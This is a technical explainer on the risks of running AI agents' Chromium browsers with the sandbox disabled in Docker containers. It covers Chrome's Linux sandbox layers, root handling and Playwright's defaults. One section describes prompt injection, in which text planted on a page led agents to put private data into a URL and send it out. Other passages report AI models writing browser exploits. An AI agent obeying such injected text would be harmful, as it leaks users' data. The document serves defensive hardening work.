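# Running AI agents with Chrome's sandbox disabled: the risk of root, and containment by unprivileged users, containers and virtual machines

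## How an AI agent's browser runs, and who could attack it

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses the steps of a task and ordinary software carries them out. Many agents need the web, and they usually reach it through Google Chrome or Chromium, the open-source project from which Google builds Chrome. The browser normally runs on a server, often inside a container and often under the administrator account. It is also often launched with the flag `--no-sandbox`, which turns off the sandbox that Chrome uses to confine the processes that handle web content. Without the sandbox, an attacker who manages to run code in the browser faces far fewer obstacles to reaching the rest of the machine.

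### The agent loop

The model acts on the browser only through the developer's application. Anthropic's *Computer use tool* documentation lists the steps, which are much the same everywhere. The application sends the model a task and a list of tools, such as taking a screenshot or clicking a point on the screen. The model returns one or more requests to use them. The application runs those requests in order, on a machine the developer controls, and sends back the results. The model then returns more requests or, if it judges the task complete, a text answer. Anthropic calls the repeated part the "agent loop", and OpenAI documents the same cycle for its own models.

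The application usually leaves the clicking and typing to a library. Playwright, from Microsoft, starts a browser and controls it from code. Browser Use, an open-source library, does the same specifically for language models. The model receives either a screenshot or a text outline of the page. A sample outline of a to-do list in the Playwright documentation contains a heading, a text box with the reference e5 and a checkbox with the reference e10. If the model outputs an instruction to type into e5, Playwright types into that text box on the page.

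Chrome has to load the page to produce even this short outline. It parses the HTML, fetches images and runs the site's JavaScript, which is code written by a stranger. This starts before the model receives any of the outline, so an attack on the browser can succeed before the model could flag the page as suspicious. Any damage would be to the developer's server, because the model provider's computers receive only the outline or the screenshot.

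### Processes, root and containers

A process is a running program with its own memory. Chrome runs as several processes. One kind, the renderer, parses pages and runs their JavaScript, so it is usually the first process a malicious page compromises. Every process runs under a user account, whose permissions determine which files the process can read or change. Root, the Linux administrator account with user ID 0, bypasses ordinary file permissions. An unprivileged user is an account without administrative powers.

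The kernel is the core of the operating system and controls the disk, the network and all the processes. To open a file or contact another machine, a process has to send the kernel a request called a system call.

A container is a group of processes with a private view of files, processes and network; Docker is the best-known tool for making them. Containers share the kernel of the host, the machine they run on. According to Anthropic's guide *Securely deploying AI agents*, a container's system calls go directly to that kernel, so a kernel bug could let code escape the container. A virtual machine has its own kernel, and hardware virtualisation separates it from the host. The whole browser can run inside either one, whether its own sandbox is on or off.

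### Browser exploits, zero-days and N-days

A browser exploit is web content that uses a bug in the browser to run the attacker's own code in a browser process. Chromium's *Security for Agents* distinguishes an exploit from a proof of concept, which demonstrates that a bug is present and is harmless by definition. Turning a proof of concept into an exploit takes work, often a great deal.

Security people sort these attacks by whether a fix exists. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026), Google's annual review of such attacks, defines a zero-day as a vulnerability that somebody maliciously exploited before a patch was publicly available. An N-day is a bug that the vendor has fixed but that is still present wherever the update is missing. A zero-day becomes an N-day when the fix ships, and from then on it is usually easier to attack, because the code of the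 fix shows where the bug is, and Chromium's code is public.

Attackers regularly exploit Chrome bugs before Google has patched them. In September 2026 Google fixed the year's seventh such zero-day, a bug in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript. According to Help Net Security's *Google fixes yet another actively exploited Chrome zero-day (CVE-2026-87491)* (2026), it let a malicious page run code "inside the sandbox". In an ordinary Chrome, the attacker would still need a second exploit, called a sandbox escape, to get from the confined process to the rest of the system. With `--no-sandbox`, that confinement is missing, so the attacker doesn't need the escape. By 10 November there had been an eighth zero-day, in Chrome's XML component, according to Kovacs's *Chrome Update Patches Exploited XML Zero-Day, Eighth This Year* (2026).

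The September release fixed 230 vulnerabilities. A server that stayed on the previous build kept all of them, though only some would be useful to an attacker. This hardly matters on a desktop, where Chrome updates itself within days. But when Li and Wang examined the server-side browsers of several AI vendors for Tencent's Xuanwu Lab, in *AI Web Crawler Security White Paper*, they found that slow updates were widespread. Some teams kept an old container image because they had tested it for a long time and feared that a new browser version would render pages differently. The Playwright documentation also recommends pinning the Docker image to a specific version, because Playwright can't find its browsers if the image and library versions don't match, but a pinned image keeps its security bugs too. Agent browsers on users' own computers can also be out of date. Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation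 in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) describes many of them as weeks or months behind on Chromium's security patches.

### Who could attack, and why they might bother

Zero-days are used mostly by well-funded groups. Charrier and colleagues counted 90 in 2025 across all kinds of software. Of those they could attribute, commercial surveillance vendors (companies that sell spyware) used more than traditional state espionage groups did, for the first time since the count began. Financially motivated criminals used nine. Browser zero-days made up less than a tenth of the 90. The Google team sees that as a sign that browser hardening is working, but it also suspects that attackers have become better at hiding. Chrome alone had reached eight by November 2026, so if the two counts follow the same rules, the decline may already be over.

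That low share is only slightly reassuring for the operator of an agent. It reflects conditions in which nearly all browsers update themselves and run with the sandbox on. It also excludes N-days, which are the more likely threat to a server with an old Chromium.

N-days are also getting easier to exploit. In *ExploitGym*, a benchmark of 898 real vulnerabilities in V8, the Linux kernel and ordinary programs, AI agents start from an input that triggers a known bug and try to build a working exploit. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on 120, and newer models have since replaced both. In *Watching GPT-5.6 Write a Chrome Exploit*, Pedhapati reports that a 2026 model wrote a complete renderer exploit for a recent Chrome with limited nudging. In *Breaking into PostHog*, Jaiswal, his colleague at the security company Hacktron, took about 36 hours to get from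 a known V8 bug to running code on another company's production system, with a Claude model writing much of the exploit. Both men are professionals, and Jaiswal describes plenty of back-and-forth with the model, so this still takes skill and time. But operators who patch a few months late can no longer count on exploits being too hard to write.

Reaching the browser is the easy part of an attack. An agent follows unvetted links from search results and other pages. It may open dozens of pages for one question and do this all day for many users. An attacker can put a page where the agent is likely to find it or, if the product accepts links from users, submit the address directly. Li and Wang point out that less obvious features also open pages, such as services that generate PDFs or load images in formatted text.

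Attackers also have reason to target an agent's browser because of the systems they can reach through it. A person's laptop holds that person's data, but a server-side browser, in Li and Wang's account, often runs in the same network segment as databases, internal APIs and the machines that run the models, and one pool of browsers may serve several products and many users at once. Code in a compromised browser can scan the internal network and read credentials from environment variables. On a rented cloud machine it can also query the metadata service, an internal address that hands out cloud credentials to programs on that machine. Li and Wang judge such targets valuable enough for an attacker to use a zero-day on, but they cite no such attack, and known bugs were enough in their own tests of live products.

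### Prompt injection is a different attack

A web page can also attack the model through prompt injection, which is text that the model mistakes for instructions. For example, a sentence on a page might tell the model to ignore the user and send data elsewhere. Anthropic warns developers that instructions on web pages or in images may override their own.

The two attacks have little in common technically. A browser exploit relies on a bug in the software that parses the page, whereas prompt injection only requires the model to follow instructions in text it reads, so it can succeed even when Chrome is fully up to date and working as intended. Trail of Bits demonstrated this on several agentic browsers by planting text that made the agent put private data into a web address and open it, which sent the data to whoever ran the site. Chrome's sandbox doesn't prevent this, because opening web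 addresses is normal browser behavior. Anthropic trains its models to resist injected instructions and scans screenshots and other tool results for them, but neither measure stops a browser exploit, which may leave no visible text on the page.

An attacker who takes over the model can do whatever the agent's tools allow, while one who takes over the browser can do whatever the operating system lets the browser process do, and the model may never detect it.

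Prompt injection and browser exploits can overlap, though. The Playwright server for language models includes an optional tool that runs arbitrary code in the server's own process, which its documentation describes as equivalent to remote code execution. If a developer enables it, injected text can lead to running code without any browser bug. Trail of Bits also warns that injection can lead to an exploit, as when a comment on a harmless forum sends the agent to a page that carries one. An exploit can lead to injection too, since an attacker who controls the browser controls what the model reads. Limits on keys, files and network access therefore help against both attacks, while the browser sandbox helps only against exploits. Browser exploits are the subject here, and prompt injection is included where it leads to the same damage.

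### The example deployment

The running example is a research agent that a small company hosts on a rented Linux server. A user types a question, and the agent searches the web, reads what it finds and writes a summary. The agent program and Chromium share one Docker container with Docker's default settings. Everything in the container runs as root, and the program starts Chromium with `--no-sandbox`. The key for the model provider's API is stored in an environment variable, a named value that a process receives at start and passes on to the processes it launches, so Chromium gets a copy unless the developer prevents it. The company has also mounted a project folder from the host into the container so that the agent can read background notes and save its summaries. Anything a process in the container writes to that folder is written to the host's disk.

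A developer can end up with the setup in the example by copying the first command from Playwright's *Docker* page and skipping the rest. According to that page, the official image runs browsers as root by default, which disables the Chromium sandbox. The page restricts the image to testing and development and advises against visiting untrusted websites with it. For crawling, it recommends a separate user and a custom seccomp profile (seccomp is a Linux filter on system calls), and Playwright repeated that advice in a later version. Browser Use's *All Parameters* page says Chromium's sandbox is on by default except in Docker, so a developer who runs Browser Use there loses the sandbox just by keeping the default.

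A break-in similar to the example has already happened in production, though no AI agent was involved. The system that Jaiswal broke into belonged to PostHog, an analytics company, which ran an outdated Chromium without a sandbox to make heatmap images. PostHog's *Security advisories* page confirms that he got a shell (a command line) in the container and read credentials from its environment variables. PostHog found no access to customer data.

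Like the key, the mounted folder is a security risk. Anthropic's deployment guide warns that even read-only access to a code directory can expose credentials, because developers leave passwords and cloud keys in configuration files there.

The difference between a safer and a riskier browser launch can look small in code. OpenAI's current sample launches Chromium through Playwright with two arguments in a single line, one that turns the sandbox on and one that passes an empty set of environment variables. That line normally works in the sample's setup, a temporary browser on the developer's own computer. In a container without the right permissions, Chromium will fail to start with its sandbox on, and a developer with a deadline may then look for a flag to turn the sandbox off.

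## How Chrome's sandbox confines a web page on Linux

Such a developer usually finds the flag `--no-sandbox`, which disables the sandbox that Chrome normally sets up when it starts on Linux. According to Chromium's *Site Isolation* overview, Chrome's developers assume that determined attackers will find ways to run code in a renderer, so they give renderers very little access to the machine. They can do this because renderers don't need direct access to the disk, the network or devices, according to Chromium's *Site Isolation Design Document*. Other Chrome processes do that work for them.

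### The processes Chrome starts

The browser process starts first and launches the others. It has all the rights of the user account that started Chrome. It is not sandboxed because it must do tasks such as saving downloads and reading the user's profile.

Early on, the browser process launches a zygote, a template process that has already loaded Chrome's libraries. When Chrome needs a renderer, the browser process sends the zygote a request. The zygote then forks, or copies itself, and the copy becomes the renderer. By the estimate in Chromium's design notes, this saves up to about 8 MB of memory per process. It also avoids a mismatch when an update replaces Chrome's files while Chrome is running, because the zygote still holds the old version. The zygote confines itself before it forks anything, so a renderer has already lost its access to files by the time it loads a page.

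Chrome also starts a GPU process, which deals with the graphics drivers, and several utility processes for smaller jobs such as audio or preparing pages for print. One of these, the network service, makes web requests on behalf of the renderers. The zygote that starts the renderers also starts most utility processes. In Chromium's launch code, a few that need a specialised sandbox, including audio, start from another zygote that has no sandbox and confine themselves after starting. All these processes communicate through Mojo, Chromium's system for passing messages between processes.

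Chromium's *Unsandboxed Processes by Platform*, last updated for version 128, lists the GPU process and the network service as unsandboxed on desktop Linux. Chromium's general description of its security model differs, giving every process except the browser process a sandbox, with weaker ones for these two. The network service is unsandboxed on Linux because Chromium's source code turns its sandbox on by default only for Windows and macOS.

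The GPU process is harder to confine because it has to initialise the graphics drivers before it can sandbox itself. By then it may be running several threads, but the code that sets up the sandbox expects only one. A renderer with more than one thread at this point crashes, whereas Chrome logs a warning and lets the GPU process continue without a sandbox. The warning is common on Linux, according to Chromium's *WARNING instead of ERROR about sandbox init*, a code change that downgraded the message because it kept misleading people investigating test failures. An attacker inside a renderer on Linux can therefore gain as much from a usable bug in the GPU process or the network service as from one in the browser process, because all three may run with the same rights.

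### Layer 1: files, network and other processes

Chromium's *Linux Sandboxing* describes two layers of confinement for the renderer. Layer 1 removes the renderer's access to most resources, and layer 2 limits how much of the kernel it can reach.

Layer 1 relies mainly on namespaces. Normally everything running on a Linux machine shares one list of processes and one set of network connections. A namespace gives a group of processes a private version of such a resource, and Docker builds containers from the same feature. A renderer in its own process ID (PID) namespace can't see the processes outside it, so it can't kill them or attach to them as a debugger would. A new network namespace has no connection to the outside, so the renderer can load web pages only by sending requests to the network service.

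Chrome removes a process's access to the file system with `chroot`, a system call that changes which directory the process treats as the top of the file tree. Gallardo's *Chromium Sandbox on Linux* describes the steps. The process creates a helper process that shares its root-directory setting. The helper changes that setting to one of its own directories under `/proc`, where Linux shows information about running processes, and then exits. This leaves the original process with an empty, read-only root directory. A directory that the process had opened earlier would still let it reach the real files, so Chrome checks for open directories and stops if it finds one.

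Creating these namespaces and calling `chroot` normally takes administrative powers, which an ordinary user's browser doesn't have. Chrome has two ways around this. The older one is a small separate program called `chrome-sandbox`, which belongs to root and carries the setuid mark, so Linux runs it as root no matter who starts it. According to Chromium's *The Linux Sandbox*, the program:

- creates the new PID and network namespaces
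- moves the process into the empty root directory
- stops most other processes from tracing it
- drops all inherited capabilities, the separate powers into which Linux divides what root may do
- switches from root back to the ordinary user

How much of this works depends on the kernel version. The helper is also a risk, because any local user can run it as root, and a bug in it could give that user control of the whole machine.

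The newer way uses user namespaces, which let a process hold root-like powers inside a private view of the system but not outside it, so no part of Chrome has to run as real root. Chrome has preferred user namespaces since version 43, released in 2015, wherever the kernel supports them. Chromium's *Linux SUID Sandbox* page describes the setuid helper as "almost but not completely removed".

With user namespaces, the browser process launches the zygote directly into new namespaces, where it has process ID 1. The zygote then enters another user namespace, gives up its view of the file system and drops every capability except `CAP_SYS_ADMIN`. It needs this very broad capability to put each renderer into its own PID namespace. The capability applies only inside the zygote's user namespace, so it gives no administrative power over the machine. Chromium's code treats any failure after the zygote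 enters that namespace as fatal, so Chrome can't continue with an incomplete layer 1.

Chrome chooses between the two methods at startup. Chromium's startup code first tests whether it can create a process in a new user namespace. If that fails, it looks for the setuid helper. If it can't use the helper either, Chrome exits rather than silently dropping layer 1. The error message reads "No usable sandbox!" and suggests `--no-sandbox` to anyone who wants to "live dangerously".

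### Layer 2: the system-call filter

A renderer without access to files or the network can still make system calls, and Linux has hundreds of them. The kernel enforces the namespaces, so a bug in how it handles any one of these calls might let the renderer break out of layer 1.

Layer 2 reduces that risk with a seccomp filter, a short program in BPF, a simple language that the kernel can run. The kernel runs the filter early in each system call, before most other kernel code handles the request, and the result decides whether the call goes ahead. The filter can also make the kernel send the process a signal. Chrome's code catches the signal and returns an error, imitates the call, or passes it to another process that is allowed to make it. Chromium uses the signal for existing code that wasn't written to run in a sandbox. Its developers need a complete list of the system calls that the confined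 code might make, including calls by libraries they didn't write, which they admit is hard to produce.

Each type of process has its own filter. The renderer's sandbox "blocks as much OS access as possible", according to Chromium's source code, but its filter has to allow new machine code because V8 compiles JavaScript into machine code while the page runs. Attackers who control a renderer can therefore still run their own instructions, but the filter limits what those instructions can get from the kernel.

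Chromium's developers keep layer 1 alongside the system call filter because it is hard to predict everything that a permitted system call can do. For example, if a strictly filtered process can change the memory of a loosely filtered one, it can make that process carry out calls that its own filter forbids. A filter can block the system calls that exist for debugging or for writing to another process's memory, but there are less obvious ways to do the same thing, such as opening certain files under `/proc`. Layer 1 closes these routes by hiding the other processes and the files. It also cuts off the network, which is difficult to do with a filter alone.

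### What happens when a compromised renderer tries to open a file

Suppose a malicious page has taken over a renderer in the example deployment, but with the browser sandbox on. If the attacker tries to directly open a configuration file in the mounted project folder, the filter blocks the system call. Even without the filter, the kernel would look for the file in an empty directory.

The remaining way is to have the browser process, which can read the folder, open the file. An attacker who controls the renderer can forge any message that the renderer could send to the browser process, including a request to load a `file://` address. The browser process therefore can't trust the contents of these messages and has to use its own records to decide whether to allow a request.

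Those records belong to the `ChildProcessSecurityPolicy` component, which is described in Chromium's *content/browser/security* directory as the reference monitor for child processes, meaning the single component that determines what each of them may do. It has separate checks for whether a child process may read a file, write one or request an address. A renderer may load `file://` addresses only if the browser process has previously directed that renderer to load one. A renderer that has only shown web pages lacks this permission, so the browser process blocks the request. The browser process kills the renderer in some other cases, such as when the renderer reports that it is showing a site it isn't allowed to show.

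To escape the sandbox, an attacker needs a mistake in these checks, a memory bug in the code that handles a message, or a bug in the part of the kernel that the filter leaves reachable. Chromium's *Threat Model And Defenses Against Compromised Renderers* includes local files among the things that a compromised renderer must not reach. Most entries in it list protective techniques, but the entry for local files has only a note that somebody needs to research them.

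The sandbox also does not protect data already in the renderer's memory. In the example deployment, this data includes the model provider's API key, because the zygote and each renderer inherit Chromium's environment variables. An attacker could read the key without opening any file and send it out in an ordinary web request.

### Site isolation

A renderer needs some data, including the page's contents, and site isolation limits that data to one website. According to Chromium's *Process Model and Site Isolation*, Chrome on desktop systems, including Linux, locks each renderer to a single site, such as `https://example.com`. An advertisement from another site therefore runs in a different process from the page around it. If the advertisement contains an exploit, the attacker gets the advertising site's data but not the surrounding page's.

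The browser process and the network service enforce the separation between sites. When a renderer requests cookies or stored data, the browser process checks the request against the renderer's site. The network service blocks sensitive types of response from other sites, such as HTML and JSON, before they reach the renderer. Images and generic binary files from other sites still reach it unless the server that holds them opts out.

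The sandbox ensures that a renderer can reach another site's data only by sending a request to a more trusted process. Without the sandbox, a compromised renderer runs under the same user account as the browser process, so it can open Chrome's profile folder and read any cookies stored there. Depending on the kernel's settings, it may also be able to read the memory of other Chrome processes. If an agent is logged in to its users' accounts, a stolen cookie often lets the thief use those accounts without a password.

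### The V8 sandbox

V8 has a sandbox separate from the browser sandbox, which Chromium also calls the "heap sandbox". The V8 sandbox works entirely inside the renderer's memory and does not affect what the operating system allows the renderer to do.

The V8 team introduced the V8 sandbox because many real attacks on Chrome start with a bug in V8. Every Chrome exploit that defenders caught in use from 2021 to 2023 started with memory corruption in a renderer, and 60% of those bugs were in V8. Such a bug typically lets an attacker overwrite data in V8's heap, the memory that holds JavaScript objects. Some of those objects used to contain pointers, the addresses of other places in memory. By changing a pointer, the attacker could read and write anywhere in the process's memory and then take over the process.

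With the V8 sandbox, Chrome reserves a large region of address space, one terabyte in the 2024 design, and puts V8's heap inside it. V8 replaces pointers within the region with 40-bit offsets from its start. A 40-bit offset is always less than a terabyte, so a corrupted one still lands inside the region. For objects outside the region, V8 stores only a position in a table of pointers, and the attacker can't reach the table. The sandbox slows typical workloads by about 1% or less. An attacker with an ordinary V8 bug needs another bug to get out of the region and control the whole renderer.

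The V8 sandbox helps much less against bugs in other parts of the renderer, which may corrupt the process's memory directly. Judging by the 2021–2023 figures, those bugs accounted for about 40% of the attacks. The V8 sandbox also doesn't restrict system calls once an attacker controls the process. In 2024 the V8 team wrote that it still had issues to resolve before the V8 sandbox became a strong security boundary.

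### What `--no-sandbox` removes and what survives

The `--no-sandbox` flag disables the sandbox for every process type that normally has one, and Chromium's list of launch flags describes it as meant for testing only. When Chrome starts with the flag, it skips the choice between user namespaces and the setuid helper, as well as the check that would otherwise make it refuse to run as root. The zygote starts as an ordinary process, so the renderers that fork from it can see the real files, the network and the other processes. When a renderer would normally install its seccomp filter, Chromium classes the process as unsandboxed and skips the filter too. With both layers gone, the renderer has the same rights as the browser process. In the example deployment, Chromium runs as root, so the renderer has root's rights inside the container.

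With Chrome's sandbox disabled, the browser still runs as separate processes, locks each renderer to a site and checks the messages it receives. Most of that no longer protects the machine, because a compromised renderer can open a file itself instead of sending a request for it. The V8 sandbox survives in full because it is built into the program and no launch flag can turn it off. Limits from outside Chrome also stay in place, such as the user account's file permissions and the separate seccomp filter that Docker applies to a container. An attacker may therefore still need an additional bug to get out of V8's memory region, but not one to get out of the renderer.

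Chrome's internal check doesn't reliably show whether the sandbox is on. Under `--no-sandbox`, it reports every child process as sandboxed so that other code testing for a sandbox keeps working. An operator can instead open `chrome://sandbox`, which lists the protections in force for renderers.

Several other flags have names similar to `--no-sandbox` but much smaller effects. `--disable-setuid-sandbox` only rules out the older helper program. Where user namespaces work, it changes nothing, because Chrome wouldn't have used the helper. Where they don't work, Chrome refuses to start. Passing it together with `--no-sandbox` has the same effect as passing `--no-sandbox` alone. `--disable-namespace-sandbox` makes Chrome use the setuid helper instead of user namespaces, and `--disable-seccomp-filter-sandbox` removes layer 2 but leaves layer 1. `--single-process` has a much larger effect, though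 its name doesn't mention a sandbox. It runs the browser and renderer code in one process, which makes the sandbox impossible.

The table shows what each type of process gets by default on desktop Linux, and what `--no-sandbox` changes.

| Process | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Under `--no-sandbox` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser process | None | None | No change |
| Zygote for renderers | Own namespaces and an empty root directory; keeps `CAP_SYS_ADMIN` inside its user namespace | None of its own; its children install theirs after the fork | No confinement |
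| Renderer | Own namespaces, an empty root directory, no direct network access | Strict seccomp filter | No confinement; same rights as the browser process |
| GPU process | None | Own seccomp filter, but often fails to start; Chromium counts the process as unsandboxed | No confinement |
| Network service | None by default | None by default | No change |
| Most other utility processes | Inherited from the zygote | Seccomp filter for their type | No confinement |
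| Utility processes with special needs, such as audio | Varies; applied after start | Varies; applied after start | No confinement |

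## Why the sandbox is switched off in containers

Developers usually pass `--no-sandbox` to get Chrome to start. Two problems stop it in an ordinary Docker container. Docker's default settings block the system calls that Chrome needs to build layer 1 of the sandbox. Chrome also exits when root launches it, and containers run as root unless the developer chooses another account. Fixing only one of these problems still leaves Chrome unable to start, whereas the flag gets past both.

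In the example deployment, Chromium's startup code checks the user account first, so without the flag the developer would see "Running as root without --no-sandbox is not supported". If the developer then creates an unprivileged user and tries again, Chromium passes that check but can't create a user namespace, so it exits with the "No usable sandbox!" message. Both messages include the flag's name, as does another in the same file for a zygote with an impossible process ID, which Chromium's developers attribute to an old kernel.

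### Docker's default seccomp profile

Docker applies its own seccomp filter to every container unless the operator overrides it. According to Docker's documentation, the default profile is an allowlist, and any system call not on it fails with a "permission denied" error. The profile blocks around 44 of the more than 300 calls in Linux, including `unshare` and `setns`, which create and join namespaces, and `clone` when a program uses it to start a process in new namespaces. Ordinary uses of `clone` still work, because programs need it to start threads and other processes.

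Docker's default seccomp profile blocks both of Chrome's methods for setting up its sandbox. The newer method creates a user namespace, which the kernel usually allows without `CAP_SYS_ADMIN`, the capability needed to create most kinds of namespace. The older method uses a setuid helper to create PID and network namespaces. Even without the profile, this would fail because root in a default container lacks `CAP_SYS_ADMIN`.

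Docker has good reason to block user namespaces, which expose a lot of extra kernel code to attack, according to Chromium's page on Ubuntu's restrictions. A process with root-like powers inside a namespace can call kernel functions that only administrators could otherwise reach, and a bug in one of them may affect the whole host. Because a container may run any software, Docker applies the block to everything. For a browser, the harm outweighs the benefit. The block closes some routes from the container into the kernel, but it also removes a much stricter filter from the renderer, the process most likely to be attacked, along with the renderer's separation from files and the network.

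Docker's and Playwright's instructions also conflict. Docker advises against changing its default seccomp profile and keeps tightening it. It recently blocked a type of socket that gives access to the kernel's cryptography functions, because a 2026 vulnerability let a process raise its privileges inside a container. On its Docker page, Playwright advises people who crawl untrusted sites to replace the profile with a copy that also allows `clone`, `setns` and `unshare`. A developer who passes `--no-sandbox` can run Chrome without changing the default profile.

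The error messages don't help much either. Chromium's test for user namespaces fails in Docker much as it would on a kernel that lacks them, and the startup code doesn't distinguish between the two cases. In an older version of the code, the message first suggested updating the kernel, which does nothing about Docker's filter. It then pointed to a page for people developing with the setuid helper and, last, to the flag, which was the only suggestion that worked immediately.

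A bug report from May 2020 shows how someone can end up disabling the sandbox. A Playwright user who was parsing external sites had built a Docker image but couldn't launch the browser because no sandbox was available. The log shows the browser in the home folder of `pwuser`, the unprivileged account that Playwright's image provides. So the user was apparently no longer running Chromium as root, and it still wouldn't start.

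### Ubuntu, and platforms the developer doesn't control

Some Linux distributions restrict user namespaces even without Docker. Ubuntu has done so since version 23.10 through AppArmor, a Linux feature that limits what individual programs may do. According to Chromium's page, Ubuntu ships an AppArmor profile that exempts Google Chrome at its standard installation path, and the Chromium package from Ubuntu's own store gets a similar exemption. Other copies of Chromium aren't covered, including the builds that Chromium's developers compile themselves and, by the same logic, the copies that Playwright downloads into a cache folder.

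The exemptions are deliberately narrow. Launchpad's *Enable unprivileged user namespace restrictions by default*, a proposal for Ubuntu 24.04, rules out a profile for bubblewrap, a general tool for confining programs, because anyone could use it to launch any program in a new user namespace. This policy makes sense, but it causes every unlisted browser to fail. In May 2024 a user of ungoogled-chromium, a variant of Chromium without Google's services, reported the "No usable sandbox!" error. GitLab's *unprivileged_userns profile interferes with Chromium sandbox* records that the system log showed AppArmor intervening when the browser tried to create a user namespace. Newer versions of the message point to the cause. TeamDev's *AppArmor Restrictions*, a help page for a framework that builds desktop programs on Chromium, reproduces one that begins by mentioning Ubuntu 23.10 and other distributions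 that have disabled the feature.

On a hosted platform, the developer may be unable to change the host's settings. In 2020, Playwright's documentation told users of Bitbucket Pipelines, a service that runs builds and tests in containers, to pass `--no-sandbox`, because the sandbox didn't work there even though Playwright's image supported it. Chromium's page also suggests the flag to people without administrative access to their machine, but warns that it "should never be used when browsing the open web". An agent has to browse the open web, so if the platform offers neither user namespaces nor a working setuid helper, the developer can only follow that warning by running the browser somewhere else.

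Removing Docker's filter doesn't always solve the problem. In a bug report about Alpine Linux's *chromium*, an unprivileged user launched Chromium 113 in a "privileged" container, where Docker applies no seccomp filter. Chromium still aborted because it found a setuid helper with the wrong owner or permissions. This happened on one processor type but not another, though the permissions were the same on both. The error message included the proper fix and didn't mention the flag, but a developer who has already given the container extra powers may well not want to debug a second mechanism.

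### Why Chrome won't start as root

Chrome's refusal to run as root took its present form in January 2017, through work that began with bug 638180, one of the most frequent causes of browser crashes since version 53. In *Namespace sandbox*, the code review for the fix, Tom Anderson traced the bug to Debian 8, which allowed only processes with `CAP_SYS_ADMIN` to create user namespaces. Chrome tested whether it could create them with the privileges it had at launch. When root launched Chrome, the test succeeded, but Chrome then gave up the capability while setting up its sandbox, so its later attempts to create namespaces failed. Anderson's fix dropped the capability before the test.

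With that change, Chrome started by root on Debian would fall back to the setuid helper, which exposed a worse problem. Chrome tests its sandbox by trying to open the root directory from inside it, which should fail, but the attempt succeeded when Chrome ran as root. A reviewer, Matthew Dempsky, guessed that this was because the helper puts the process into an empty directory that nobody has permission to open, and root bypasses file permissions. He asked which user ID the sandboxed processes had, adding that if the renderers were running as root, "that seems really bad to me". Anderson found that they had user ID 0, which is root, and agreed that it sounded bad.

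Chrome already showed a dialog box on the desktop refusing to run as root, but anyone could bypass it with `--user-data-dir`, an ordinary option that sets the profile folder. The developers first considered refusing root only when Chrome used the setuid helper, since renderers didn't keep user ID 0 under the newer method. Another reviewer, jln, objected that a process with user ID 0 and no capabilities, restricted to an empty directory, was probably only weakly confined, because some older kernel interfaces don't go through the file system. The seccomp filter would cover most of them, but layer 1 is supposed to work without it. jln also thought it strange for a product to work as root or not depending on low-level details users never see.

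The developers adopted jln's proposal that Chrome stop for any root user, with `--no-sandbox` as "an extreme override". Dempsky saw no reason to remove the override if it took only a single condition in the code, because the developers could only do so much to "prevent users from shooting themselves in the foot". Anderson committed the change on 11 January 2017. The developers later found that Chrome crashed before it could display the dialog box, so they added the console message that people now see on servers.

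The security reasoning was sound for the users the reviewers had in mind. Anderson worried about people who right-click a desktop icon and choose to run the browser as root, and who would think it was broken if it exited without explanation. In a container, though, root is the default account. The rule was meant to prevent renderers from running as root inside a weakened sandbox, but in the example deployment, the override leaves them running as root with no sandbox at all.

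The refusal also affected people who weren't really root. Some desktop users ran the whole browser inside an unprivileged user namespace, for example to send only one program's traffic through a VPN, and the browser had user ID 0 only within that namespace. In April 2017, Cernekee's *Fix unprivileged user namespace regression* added an exception that checks who owns the root directory. The owner appears as an unmapped user in such a namespace, but as user ID 0 for real root. A reviewer pointed out that this works only if the process hasn't moved to a different root directory.

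Containers normally have their own directory tree, so the test may not recognise a container whose root account is harmless on the host. Cernekee did report that Chrome started as root "inside a container", but didn't describe the container. The startup check that prints the console message had no such exception in the older code quoted above, and exited for any process with user ID 0. The exception doesn't affect the example deployment, because root in a default Docker container has the same user ID 0 as root on the host, a case Cernekee never meant it to cover.

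### How the workaround became the default

The documentation for Playwright 1.1 strongly discouraged running without the sandbox and explained how to install the setuid helper by hand. Later in 2020, the change *feat: introduce chromiumSandbox launch option* added a setting for the sandbox, which was initially on by default.

In the same period, a Playwright developer explained in the commit *fix: pass --no-sandbox by default to Chromium* why the project was turning the sandbox off by default. Users kept reporting trouble with it. The team had tried to solve this with a Docker configuration, but it required users to run Docker with a special seccomp profile, so the "majority ends up using `--no-sandbox` anyway". Passing the flag by default would save them the trouble. The commit also removed the seccomp profile from the recommended `docker run` command.

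That commit is in a developer's own copy of the repository. The change that reached users was a different one, "disable chromium sandbox by default", one of the 167 commits in Playwright 1.5.0, released in October 2020. It reversed the new setting. Playwright's *BrowserType* page, in a copy from around version 1.60, still gives the default for `chromiumSandbox` as false, and Playwright's *Release notes* list no change to it between 1.55 and 1.65, the latest version.

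The developer gave no figures for the "majority", and a maintainer's impression comes largely from bug reports, which people whose sandbox works have no reason to file. Even if the estimate was right, the new default also affected everyone else. Playwright launches Chromium without first trying the sandbox, so Chromium runs unsandboxed even on a laptop where the sandbox would have worked, with no error message. Chromium's developers, by contrast, had made Chrome exit rather than silently continue without layer 1.

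The default also undermines Playwright's advice for crawling. According to the Docker page, Chromium needs the modified seccomp profile to run with its sandbox, but the page doesn't mention `chromiumSandbox`. A developer who follows the page by using that profile and an unprivileged user, but leaves `chromiumSandbox` at its default, removes both obstacles to the sandbox and still launches Chromium without it. The page correctly explains that root disables the sandbox, but omits that the library disables it by default for any account.

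Turning the sandbox back on can bring back the old failures. In *Chromium sandboxing failed*, recent-teal, who ran the crawling library Crawlee in a Docker container, saw the browser fail only after an upgrade, which suggests that the new version had started trying to use the sandbox. Playwright's error message labels configuring the environment to support sandboxing as the "preferred" fix and launching Chromium with `chromiumSandbox: false` as the "alternative". The message doesn't list the disadvantages of the alternative, and the user asked what they were.

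### What agent tools do now

Agent developers inherited these choices, often through Playwright. Playwright MCP is a server that lets a language model control a browser through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools. A guide to its Docker image, hosted on the documentation site Mintlify, reproduces the build file. The image switches to an unprivileged account called `node`, so Chromium's refusal to run as root with its sandbox on doesn't apply, but it still launches Chromium with `--no-sandbox`. The guide says to "always" pass the flag in Docker "due to kernel restrictions" and adds that the container itself provides isolation.

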